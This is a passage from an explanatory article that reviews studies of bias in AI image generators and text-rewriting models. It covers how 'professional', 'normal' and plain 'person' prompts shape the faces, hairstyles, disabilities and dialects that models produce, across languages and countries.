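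With only one picture per hairstyle, any small difference between pictures could have affected the result. ChatGPT may also have changed the faces along with the hair. Amazon's face-comparison tool found no similarity between the Black woman with a large afro and with a short one, or between the white woman with long straight hair and with a bob, although the tool may have failed.

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) used far more pictures. The team generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. Six image-reading models then chose between paired words to describe each person, such as "competent" or "incompetent" and "stylish" or "unstylish". "Professional" wasn't in any of the 25 pairs, but business clothes were among the features. The table shows by how many percentage points clothing raised the share of favourable choices compared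 with the original portrait.

| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional or business | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Difference | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Kolli and colleagues conclude that clothes matter more for older people. But the clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the original portraits showed only the head and shoulders, so part of each gain may come from the wider view. Comparing business clothes with casual ones avoids this problem, and the advantage of business clothes is then about the same at every age, apparently six or seven points.

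Changing the hairstyle lowered the share of favourable choices by about two points on average. This average combines different styles and racial groups, so it doesn't show whether the models share the bias that Koval and Rosette found in people.

A user may also have trouble getting a generator to draw a hairstyle they want to keep. Blanca Burch, who generated more than 600 images for a study of braided and textured hair, told AfroTech that the tools could draw box braids but were less reliable with lemonade braids and different kinds of locs.

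### "Make this more professional"

When a language model is asked to make writing more professional, it can remove signs of where the writer comes from. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", a normal sentence in Indian business English. A model turned it into a request to complete the task and respond promptly. The new version keeps the request but loses "kindly", which in Indian English also conveys respect for someone of higher rank.

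The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They searched the texts for 108 words, polite phrases and grammatical patterns typical of the first three varieties. Five small open models then rewrote every text under three instructions. The first asked for a "more professional" and grammatically correct text, the second asked for better clarity and grammar, and the third added a request to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions".

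The average share of markers erased was 11.6 per cent with the "professional" instruction, 9.3 per cent with the clarity instruction and 8.2 per cent with the request to preserve the writer's voice. Yet the paper also reports that the "professional" instruction erased 53.1 per cent of all marker instances. Both figures can be correct if many of the texts contained no markers:

average per text = share of texts with markers × average share erased in those texts

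Suppose 20 out of 100 texts contain one marker each, and a model erases ten of those markers. It has erased half of the markers, but the average erasure rate across all 100 texts is 10 per cent, because the 80 texts without markers count as zero.

According to the paper, texts without markers were left out, but its averages seem to include them. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers, so more than half must have had none. The averages cover 7,450 outputs per instruction, which is five for every text, one from each model. If about 22 per cent of the texts had markers, an erasure rate of 53.1 per cent in those texts would give the reported average of 11.6.

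The 53.1 per cent figure is therefore the better estimate of how likely a phrase like "do the needful" is to be erased. The lower averages are still useful for comparing instructions, because the same texts pull all of them down. If those texts lower each average by the same proportion, the clarity instruction erased roughly 43 per cent of the markers and the request to preserve the writer's voice roughly 38 per cent. About four-fifths of the erasure under the "professional" instruction would then have happened under the clarity instruction, which didn't use the word.

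These figures are imprecise. The five models' separate results under the "professional" instruction average 12.2 per cent, not 11.6. A program counted the markers by matching patterns, and no speakers of the three varieties judged whether the new versions had lost anything. Some changes, such as turning "discuss about" into "discuss", are what many people want from a grammar check.

The "professional" instruction erased 71.5 per cent of polite phrases and other social markers, 56.3 per cent of grammatical patterns and 37.1 per cent of regional words. For example, "Respected sir" became "Hello".

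The models also varied. Qwen3-8B erased an average of 3.5 per cent of the markers, and Mistral-7B erased 20.5 per cent. Navneet and colleagues think Qwen erased fewer because its training included more varieties of English. But Qwen's versions were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, which this doesn't explain. Some of its outputs may have included comments that repeated the original phrases, which would have kept the markers and lowered the similarity, though this is a guess.

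Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice reduced the erasure by 29 per cent. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that similar instructions reduced the changes in style by about a third when models from three companies rewrote personal stories, but the style still moved in the same direction. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in stories that were already formal, so the models seemed to push both towards one middle style.

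A rewrite can also keep a marker that no longer serves its social function. In Mistral's rewrites, the share of such cases rose from 8 to 23 per cent when the model was told to preserve markers. Copying marked phrases directly into the output worked better than telling the model to keep them, and reduced erasure by 47 per cent in a trial with 200 texts.

Models may change a writer's style without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. When asked for a regional style, models can exaggerate it. In an experiment described in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), ChatGPT-4 was asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. It overdid the style and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin,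 producing a poor imitation of how a Nigerian academic would write.

### When the model suggests the next words

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest language model.

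The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Indian writing moved more towards the Americans' unaided style than American writing moved towards the Indians'. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali with AI help mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings, but left out details of worship that appeared in texts written without AI help.

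The leave request is the closest of the four tasks to professional writing. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 per cent when they had suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55 per cent of the emails written with suggestions, so few differences remained that the classifier could use. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

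It's less clear that the emails became Western. The most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are stock phrases in business emails in many places, so both groups may have moved towards a template. The sample was also small, with 53 emails written alone and 65 with suggestions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model made the writer's native language harder to identify. The paper describes this effect as an upper bound because the model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use such tools more selectively.

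In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) studied signs of the writer's mood. They had four open models rewrite messages that people had labelled for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The requests included polishing the message and making it sound "more professional". They then tested how well programs could recover the labels from the new versions. For every 10 per cent of a message that a model changed, the programs' ability to rank messages fell by 9.7 per cent for toxicity and 7.8 per cent for politeness, but by less than 1 per cent for irony and topic.

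With the general request, one model, Llama-3.1-8B, removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it. It turned a prediction about "some drunk moron" into a neutral sentence about another incident. Most people who want to sound professional would welcome that change, but it makes hostile people harder for moderators to spot. Retraining a program on polished messages recovered only 39 per cent of the lost information about toxicity, because messages with different levels of hostility had become nearly the same.

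All the readers in this study were programs, and human readers might notice other clues. The amount of information lost also depended on how heavily the model edited. Qwen3-14B changed about 10 per cent of each message when asked to polish it, and kept at least 94 per cent of the information about every social quality tested.

### Reasons to want the standard version

Many users ask for professional writing because they expect readers to reward it, and they may be right. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) examined emails that people wrote in a game where the outcome depended partly on tone. Many contained the right message but sounded curt or annoyed. A language model rewrote them to be more formal and empathetic, and according to the paper, the more professional tone likely helped to reverse some decisions.

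A standard style can also save time and prevent misunderstandings. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants finished their texts 35 per cent faster with suggestions. Someone in Boston may not know that "prepone" means to move a meeting earlier. An Indian writer who asks for a more professional email to a client there may want the changes that Navneet and colleagues count as erasure. The same writer might want to keep "kindly" in an email to a manager in Delhi.

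The advantage may shrink as more people use these tools. Chen and Chen cite research suggesting that a well-written job application reveals less about the applicant once anyone can easily generate one. They also cite a study in which people thought a friend had made less effort if they learned that the friend had used AI to write a message.

The same argument is much weaker for photos. Koval and Rosette's results suggest that a Black applicant to a consulting firm might benefit from having straight hair in the photo, but editing it this way would accommodate a bias, and the photo would no longer match the person who came to the interview. Wang could have benefited from a blazer and a plain background with her face unchanged.

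Users can reduce the guesswork by naming the reader, for example "a client in Boston who has never worked with us", and by asking for a list of changed phrases. Photo editors could treat "professional" as a request about clothes, lighting and background, and leave skin, facial features and hair alone unless the user asks to change them.

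## "Normal" people and the person with no description

Most adults have had some tooth decay, yet a dentist who says your teeth look normal means they have none. The dentist is using "normal" to mean "as things should be", not "usual".

People often blend the two meanings. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what amount was normal.

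| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Romantic partners in a lifetime | 8.0 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, about twice as many as chance would produce. Romantic partners were one exception. Only about 30 people answered each version of a question, and the researchers had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

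An experiment with an invented hunting tool gives stronger evidence that the ideal affects what people call normal. Participants saw 100 examples of different lengths, each graded for how well it worked. Those then asked to show a normal one were influenced by both the average length and the best length, while those asked to show an average one did not move towards the best length. "A normal woman" and "an average woman" may therefore be different requests, even if the user has never thought about the difference.

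### A normal family

Suppose 30 per cent of the families in a country have one parent. A picture of a mother and her son would then show a common kind of family, but a user who thinks children should live with two parents might not accept it as normal.

A picture can also match that user's ideal yet show an uncommon family. Suppose 70 per cent of families have two parents, 40 per cent have two children and 50 per cent live in a detached house. If these features are independent, only 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14 per cent, of families have all three. A model that always combines them would never show the other 86 per cent of families, although each feature is common by itself.

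Very few audits seem to have used "normal", "average" or "ordinary" in the prompt, and none appears to have measured how adding "normal" to "a family" changes the images. In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion generated apparently straight couples for "a happy family", but that prompt doesn't test the effect of "normal".

The closest match is "a typical Australian family", one of 55 prompts that Leaver and Srdarov gave five image generators in May 2024 (*‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, 2025). The families were overwhelmingly white, suburban and heterosexual. Meta's generator drew "an Australian's house" as a brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool, and "an Aboriginal Australian's house" as a grass-roofed hut on red dirt. ChatGPT made a similar distinction when the researchers tried the two prompts again in August 2025.

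Most of the evidence on "normal" people comes from prompts with no adjective, such as "a person". The people a model draws by default may differ from those it would draw for "a normal person". People have little reason to write "normal" in a caption except to contrast with something abnormal, so the word could even make a picture look medical. This is a guess, but comparing a model's images for the two prompts could settle it.

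### "A person" in 2023

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) studied the plain prompt early on, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, beginning with "a front-facing photo of a person", and used CLIP to measure how closely the pictures from the plain prompt resembled those from prompts that named a gender, continent or country.

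On a scale where 1 means identical, the pictures of "a person" scored 0.71 for resemblance to people from Europe and 0.68 for North America, but only 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. The difference between men (0.64) and women (0.59) was much smaller, so the study gives stronger evidence that the pictures look Western than that they look male. The score for people of non-binary gender was 0.41.

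The same pattern appeared within a continent. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" resembled pictures of people from Australia (0.77) and New Zealand (0.74) far more than pictures of people from Papua New Guinea (0.31). These scores measure how similar the pictures are, not how many people they show, and they agreed well with the researchers' own judgements of similarity.

### Four ways to ask for anyone

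Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, counted people in 3,200 pictures from two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each system made 400 pictures for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic".

The face classifier DeepFace labelled 96.4 per cent of the people white. The study's abstract gives the figure as over 96 per cent for both systems, but it was 95.9 per cent for Gemini and 96.9 per cent for GPT. DeepFace found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT's. The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

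Women made up 93.7 per cent of the people in Gemini's pictures and 29.4 per cent of those in GPT's. The table also shows how many people had skin of type III or darker on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Type III or darker, Gemini | Type III or darker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 71.4% | 5.7% |
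| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 48.7% | 10.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 30.8% | 7.0% |

GPT's default gender depends on which of four near-synonyms the user types, which complicates any measurement of how another word changes the result. If "beautiful" produced 90 per cent women with either noun, its effect would be 54 percentage points for "a person" and 89 for "a human being".

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male bias in training data, while OpenAI's system stayed closer to the data. The study doesn't test this. Some downloadable models also lean male and others female, so the difference could have arisen without a deliberate correction. Both companies have since released newer versions.

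### Separating skin from lighting

Generated portraits often have warm, cinematic lighting, which can make skin look darker than it would in daylight. Balestri's program therefore corrected each picture before measuring the skin:

1. It evened out the contrast between light and dark areas, then blended the result equally with the original picture.
2. It ignored the face, took the brightest pixels in the background as a stand-in for white, and shifted the colours of the whole picture to match.
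3. It used a map of 468 points on the face to find the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
4. It sorted the skin pixels into four groups by colour and averaged the largest groups, so that glare and deep shadow had less influence.
5. It matched the average to the nearest colour on three skin-tone scales, including Fitzpatrick.

Using the background avoids a common error, in which a program treats brown skin as a colour cast and bleaches it. But the method can still go wrong if the brightest thing behind the person is a yellow wall. It also can't remove make-up. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, and suggests this partly explains why their skin measured darker than the men's.

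The differences between prompts need another explanation. Gemini drew almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", yet 71 per cent had skin of type III or darker for "a person" and 31 per cent for "someone". Of the four prompts, "someone" produced the most women and the lightest average skin tone from GPT.

DeepFace labelled 96 per cent of the people in both systems' pictures white, but the two systems differed widely in skin tone. About 45 per cent of the people in Gemini's pictures had skin of type III or darker, compared with 8 per cent in GPT's. Many white people have type III skin, so the race labels may still be right, but Balestri reports no human check of them.

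### Compared with which population?

Whether a model draws too many white people depends on the population one compares it with. A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the population|

The sum covers all the groups. A TVD of 0.45 means that 45 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the population.

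Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared portraits from eight downloadable models, four Western and four Chinese, with several population benchmarks. Each model made 1,000 portraits of "a person", and a classifier estimated gender, race and age. On average, 49 per cent of the faces were classified as White, far fewer than in Balestri's study but well above the researchers' estimate of 11 per cent for the world. The Western models' excess of White faces was smaller when measured against the populations of the United States and Europe.

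The verdict on the Chinese model Hunyuan-DiT changes completely with the benchmark. About 90 per cent of its faces were Asian, which here means East or Southeast Asian. With only two categories, "Asian" and "everyone else", the TVD is 0.01 when the benchmark is China, where about 91 per cent of people are Han Chinese. It is about 0.6 when the benchmark is the world's population, which is roughly 29 per cent East and Southeast Asian.

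All eight models overrepresented people aged 20 to 39 relative to both the global and the regional benchmarks. In six of them, this age group made up more than 80 per cent of the faces.

The researchers also added emotion words to the plain prompt, so the effect of each word can be measured. "Happy" changed the mix of gender, race and age least, with an average TVD of 0.17 from the plain prompt, and "angry" changed it most, with 0.48. The share of people aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5 per cent for "a person" to 53.8 per cent for "an angry person". The person with no description is therefore demographically closer to a happy person than to an angry one. This fits the blend of usual and ideal that people call normal, but it may just be because people tend to smile for photographs.

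### Young Black women

A model can also look acceptable on each feature separately and still leave out a combination of them. Wei and colleagues compared how often the models drew young (under 40) Black women with the rate expected if age, race and gender were independent. Four models drew almost no Black people. The table shows the other four.

| Model | Young | Women | Black | Young Black women, expected | Young Black women, drawn |
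|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |

With 1,000 pictures per model, the shortfalls for FLUX and Qwen-Image could be chance, but those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Wan2.1 are too large to be. Wei and colleagues treat Wan2.1 as the exception because its 6.4 per cent is above their world estimate of 5.3 per cent. But based on its own shares of young people, women and Black people, it should have drawn about 50 per cent more than it did.

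### Comparing the pictures with the census

Prompts that name a job or a place have a more obvious benchmark than "a person" does. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. US courts accept such details as proxies, meaning that they can reveal racial discrimination when race isn't mentioned. Three models made 100 pictures per prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the people by race, and the researchers compared the results with US census data.

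| Model | Average TVD from the census |
|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 0.31 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.45 |

By this measure, Stable Diffusion did worst. But it produced the widest range of skin tones, and Mucher and colleagues point out that its large share of Asian people is closer to the global mix. That would be a reasonable defence for "a CEO", since CEOs work all over the world, but not for "a person from Baltimore".

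A single distance score can also hide which groups are missing. FLUX and Imagen had almost the same score, yet only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures, or about 1 per cent, showed someone whom Gemini classified as Black. Imagen fell short of the Black population share for every prompt where that share was above 5 per cent. Stable Diffusion's skin tones were varied, but its faces resembled one another more than those of the other two models did. Its pictures for "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" included two nearly identical faces.

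The figures for Hispanic people are the least reliable, because Gemini and two human raters often disagreed about who looked Hispanic. Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of target to the schools and other institutions that buy such systems, and do not recommend the census as one.

### When disability goes unmentioned

A person with a disability could be deaf, have epilepsy or use a wheelchair. Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, had people label pictures of "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman" from four image models. For every model and both prompts, at least 98 per cent of the pictures showed a wheelchair. DALL-E 3 mostly drew young people who didn't look sad, whereas the people in 78 per cent of Midjourney's pictures did. Tevissen suspects that hidden additions to the prompt made DALL-E 3's pictures more cheerful.

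Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, tested the broader phrase "a person with a disability" on Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. They made 100 pictures from this prompt and 100 from each of three more specific prompts, then used CLIP to measure how closely the first set resembled the others.

| Compared with "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
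|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both models therefore defaulted to impaired mobility when depicting disability, though DALL-E 3 did so less strongly. The wording may have contributed, because "a person with mobility impairment" is also the phrase most like the general prompt. Tevissen's counts make it unlikely that wording alone explains the result.

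When a condition has no visible sign, a picture has to suggest it through mood or setting. Tian and colleagues asked three people to compare pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder with pictures of people with physical or sensory disabilities. The raters judged the pictures of mental disorders more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 41 of 48 for DALL-E 3. We would expect some sadness in a picture of depression, but the models also tended to put people with mental disorders alone in dark rooms.

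Neither study tested prompts that leave disability out, but the University of Toronto's 120 pictures of ordinary men and women offer some direct evidence, since none showed a visibly disabled person. The true rate is probably below 2.5 per cent, because at that rate a set of 120 would include no visibly disabled people only about 5 per cent of the time. Tevissen cites an estimate that about 15 per cent of people have a disability, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because many disabilities wouldn't show in a photograph.

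These results suggest that some people rarely appear under either description. A woman with a hearing aid is unlikely to appear for "a woman", because the default shows no disability, or for "a disabled woman", because that prompt produces a woman in a wheelchair. A user would probably have to ask for the hearing aid.

### Artists who changed their ideas

People who see these norms may adapt their own work to them. Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026), in *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, asked 14 illustrators, designers and other visual professionals in Western Europe to make two illustrations with Stable Diffusion. All had little or no experience with image generators. One was for a recording of footsteps, birds and wind, and the other was for a news story about a man in his forties and his grandmother in her nineties, who had visited every US national park together.

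When illustrating the story, Stable Diffusion often left out the grandson or made him as old as his grandmother. When participants gave fewer details, the grandmother appeared with white hair, glasses and a cane. People have a similar picture in mind. In another of Bear and Knobe's studies, participants rated a grandmother who sometimes gets grumpy as more average, but considered a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories a better example of a grandmother.

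Some participants switched to conventional phrases such as "family portrait". Others changed their concept to suit what the system seemed able to draw, or dropped it and worked from whatever came out first. One said, "I assisted the tool, but I don't know if the tool needed it."

Not every failure here reflects a norm. A model that mixes up which person should be old may just be bad at following long prompts, and the participants' inexperience probably contributed. Either way, the artist gets an ordinary old couple instead of the unusual pair of travellers. Dutoit and Caramiaux suggest that software could caption each finished picture and compare the caption with the prompt, to show users which details the system added or left out.

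## Judgements across languages and countries

Two users in Seoul may picture different people when they type "a beautiful woman", as may a user in Seoul and a user in Lagos. If most of the disagreement is between people in the same country, giving each country its own standard would resolve only a small part of it.

### How far people agree about faces

In *Maxims or Myths of Beauty*, Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) pooled earlier studies in which people rated the attractiveness of faces, mostly from photographs. They estimated how reliable a panel's average ratings were and how closely one person's ratings matched another's. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

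| Adult raters | Studies | Panel averages | Two individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture and ethnic group | 67 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Same culture, different ethnic groups | 6 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Different countries and ethnic groups | 9 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Langlois and colleagues prefer the panel figures, and suggest that people everywhere may share a standard of beauty. But averaging hides personal taste, because one rater's quirks cancel out another's. The usual formula shows how quickly this happens:

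panel reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the agreement between two people and n is the number of people on the panel. With r at 0.47, a panel of ten reaches 0.90, as in the first row. Two people with an r of 0.47 would still often disagree. If their ratings follow a bell curve, they would prefer the same face in about 66 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

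The rows come from different studies with different faces, and results varied widely within each row, so the last row doesn't show that people agree more with foreigners than with their neighbours.

In 2006, the psychologist Hönekopp proposed a way to separate shared from private taste. People rate the same faces twice. If everybody rates a face highly, that counts as shared taste. If one person likes a face more than others do, and still does the second time, that counts as private taste. Changes that don't last count as noise. The private share is then:

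private share = private variation / (private variation + shared variation)

Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgements of facial attractiveness. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, the split depended considerably on how varied the faces were.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method with 95 young women in Vienna, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks in two sessions a week apart. Among those who followed their own taste, the private variation for faces was 0.677 and the shared variation 1.179, a private share of 36 per cent. Including how generous each woman's ratings were overall raises that share to 44 per cent. For the artworks, the private share was 74 to 79 per cent. Two women's ratings of the artworks correlated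 at only about 0.2, yet the reliability of the average rating was 0.92. A panel's average rating can therefore be highly reliable even when its members agree very little.

Leder and colleagues told the other women to rate the pictures as people in general would, and the private share for faces fell to between 27 and 33 per cent. In preference training, if raters think their job is to predict the common opinion, the developer will record less disagreement than there is.

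Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues studied where private taste comes from. They tested more than 35,000 volunteers through a research website, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), and then compared identical with non-identical twins. Medical News Today reports that two randomly chosen participants agreed only 48 per cent on average, even after adjusting for people's own inconsistency. That is close to Hönekopp's even split.

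The twins' differences in taste came mostly from experiences that people raised in the same family don't share. A later twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, also found that relatives' preferences were only slightly more alike than strangers'. But genes substantially affected how typical a person's taste was.

### What a shared ranking leaves open

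These results weaken the simplest version of the claim that a model reflects one culture's standard of beauty. If two people from the same country often disagree about a face, a model that always draws the same look will disappoint many users even in the country whose taste it reflects. Replacing American raters with Korean ones might also change the ranking of faces less than expected.

But most of this research asks people to rank faces that a researcher has already chosen. In *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness*, Czech raters and two groups of raters of Vietnamese origin rated Vietnamese faces similarly, although an average face shape mattered more to the Czechs. An image model isn't given a set of faces, so it may not draw a Vietnamese face at all. People can agree on every ranking within a group and still expect different groups when they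 hear "a beautiful woman". The attractiveness programs that Alvero and colleagues used were trained on ratings from different people, and they also differed in which group's faces they scored highest.

Agreement on faces may not extend to bodies either. Langlois and colleagues left out studies that didn't show the face. In 1951, Ford and Beach catalogued differences between societies in preferred body weight. Their evidence is old, but it is a reason not to assume that people everywhere prefer the lean bodies image models draw by default.

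The case that a model's default reflects one culture's norm is therefore weaker for face shape than for what surrounds the face, such as the body, clothes, hairstyle and room. Models choose these too, and we can learn little about them from a ranking of cropped portraits.

### The same word in nine languages

A user's language could change the standard a model applies, even if the user's taste stays the same. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested this with MAGBIG, a set of prompts covering 20 adjectives and 150 occupations in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The adjectives include "ambitious", "gentle", "pleasant" and "intellectual", but not "beautiful", "professional" or "normal".

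A typical adjective prompt was "a photo of the face of an ambitious person". Five downloadable models made 100 pictures per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total, and a program classified the faces as male or female. Running the same test on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would have cost more than $30,000, which helps explain why large multilingual audits tend to use smaller models.

To measure the skew, the researchers calculated how far each prompt's results were from an even split:

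skew = average of |share of women − 0.5|

The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, and 0.5 if every prompt gives only one gender. All five models were clearly skewed overall, though less for adjectives than for occupations. The size of the skew varied between languages. For example, the model MultiFusion's pictures of occupations were substantially more skewed in Spanish than in French.

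Like entropy, this score doesn't show which group gained, so "ambitious" would score 0.3 whether it produced 80 per cent men or 80 per cent women. Keeping the plus and minus signs doesn't solve this when scores are averaged over many words, because words that lean male cancel out those that lean female. Friedrich and colleagues found that such an average was nearly always around zero, even though individual prompts were far from balanced.

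In the researchers' most striking example, the model AltDiffusion made six pictures of an "ambitious" person per language, and the German prompt produced only women while the Japanese prompt produced only men. But six pictures is a very small sample. A model with no gender preference would produce six people of the same gender about once in 32 sets, so 20 adjectives in nine languages would yield five or six such sets by chance. AltDiffusion also doesn't officially support German, and the researchers found that models often produced nearly random pictures from languages they hadn't been trained on.

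The adjective results also don't show how much each adjective changed the gender split in each language, because the researchers don't report the split for a plain "person", which may also differ between languages.

### When translation changes the word

A translation can be correct and still change what the model draws. The English word "doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but a German translator has to choose between "Doktorin", which means a woman, and "Doktor", which can mean either a man or a doctor of any gender. In one test with otherwise identical settings, MultiFusion produced almost the same picture for "doctor" and "Doktor", except for the person's apparent gender.

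Grammar explains only part of the variation. Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender, yet prompts in both languages also gave skewed results. Across the nine languages, Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between the skew and how gendered a language's grammar is.

Adjectives pose a different problem, because the closest equivalent in another language may praise or criticise a slightly different quality. MAGBIG's Chinese prompt for "a sensitive person" uses *mingan renwu*, which would usually suggest a politically sensitive figure rather than someone whose feelings are easily hurt. A native speaker of each language had reviewed the translations and corrected about 10 per cent of them, mostly because of ambiguous words. If an audit found that the Chinese prompt produced older people or more men, the cause could be the translation rather than a Chinese idea of sensitivity.

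The same problem would affect a test of "professional" or "normal", because a translator would have to choose between each word's meanings. One could ask speakers of each language which pictures the word fits before giving it to a model. People who share a language may still have different standards. For example, models removed polite phrases of Indian English when making emails "more professional".

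German writers can avoid specifying a lawyer's gender by writing "Jurist\*in", which combines the masculine and feminine forms. When prompts used this form, the models tended to draw women. Friedrich and colleagues think this happens because the text encoder splits the word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. Without the star, these pieces form "Juristin", the ordinary word for a female lawyer, so the model receives very similar input for both words.

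Describing the occupation instead of naming it usually reduced the skew but didn't remove it. It also made the pictures fit the occupation slightly less well, and the models needed more attempts to produce 100 recognisable faces (for MultiFusion, the median rose from 109 to 122). Asking directly for a woman worked much better, producing almost only women in the languages tested. Dai and colleagues found a much lower success rate for requests that went against a default, but they tested only skewed scenes.

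Some commercial systems may translate every prompt into English before generating an image. Companies rarely disclose this, though AlgorithmWatch found DALL-E 3 rewriting a German prompt in English. Translation could make results more consistent across languages, but it would also give a Japanese user whatever look the model associates with the English word.

### Customs in ten countries

Prompts about customs are a clearer test than a single adjective, because people who grew up with a custom can say what is missing from an image. For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. One was for an image of a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. It didn't mention a priest or a sacred fire,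 but someone familiar with such weddings would expect both.

The team started with descriptions of customs in the Cultural Atlas, an educational website that draws on community interviews. GPT-4o turned these into prompts, and people from each country checked them. Four image models (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev) then each made one picture per prompt. Imagen refused 290 prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children. The final set contained 3,637 pictures.

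Each picture was rated by three people who were born in the relevant country, held its nationality and had spent most of their childhood there. All except some of the Chinese raters still lived there. The raters scored the match between picture and prompt as none, partial or complete. If they scored it below complete, they had to explain whether the problem was with something stated in the prompt or something left unstated.

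Raters gave less than full marks 44 per cent of the time. The paper's summary gives the rate at which models missed expectations as 68 per cent for stated ones and 49 per cent for unstated ones, but both figures are percentages of the ratings below full marks. The last column below converts them to percentages of all ratings.

| What the rater found wrong | Share of low ratings | Share of all ratings |
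|---|---|---|
| Only something stated | 50.3% | 22% |
| Only something unstated | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

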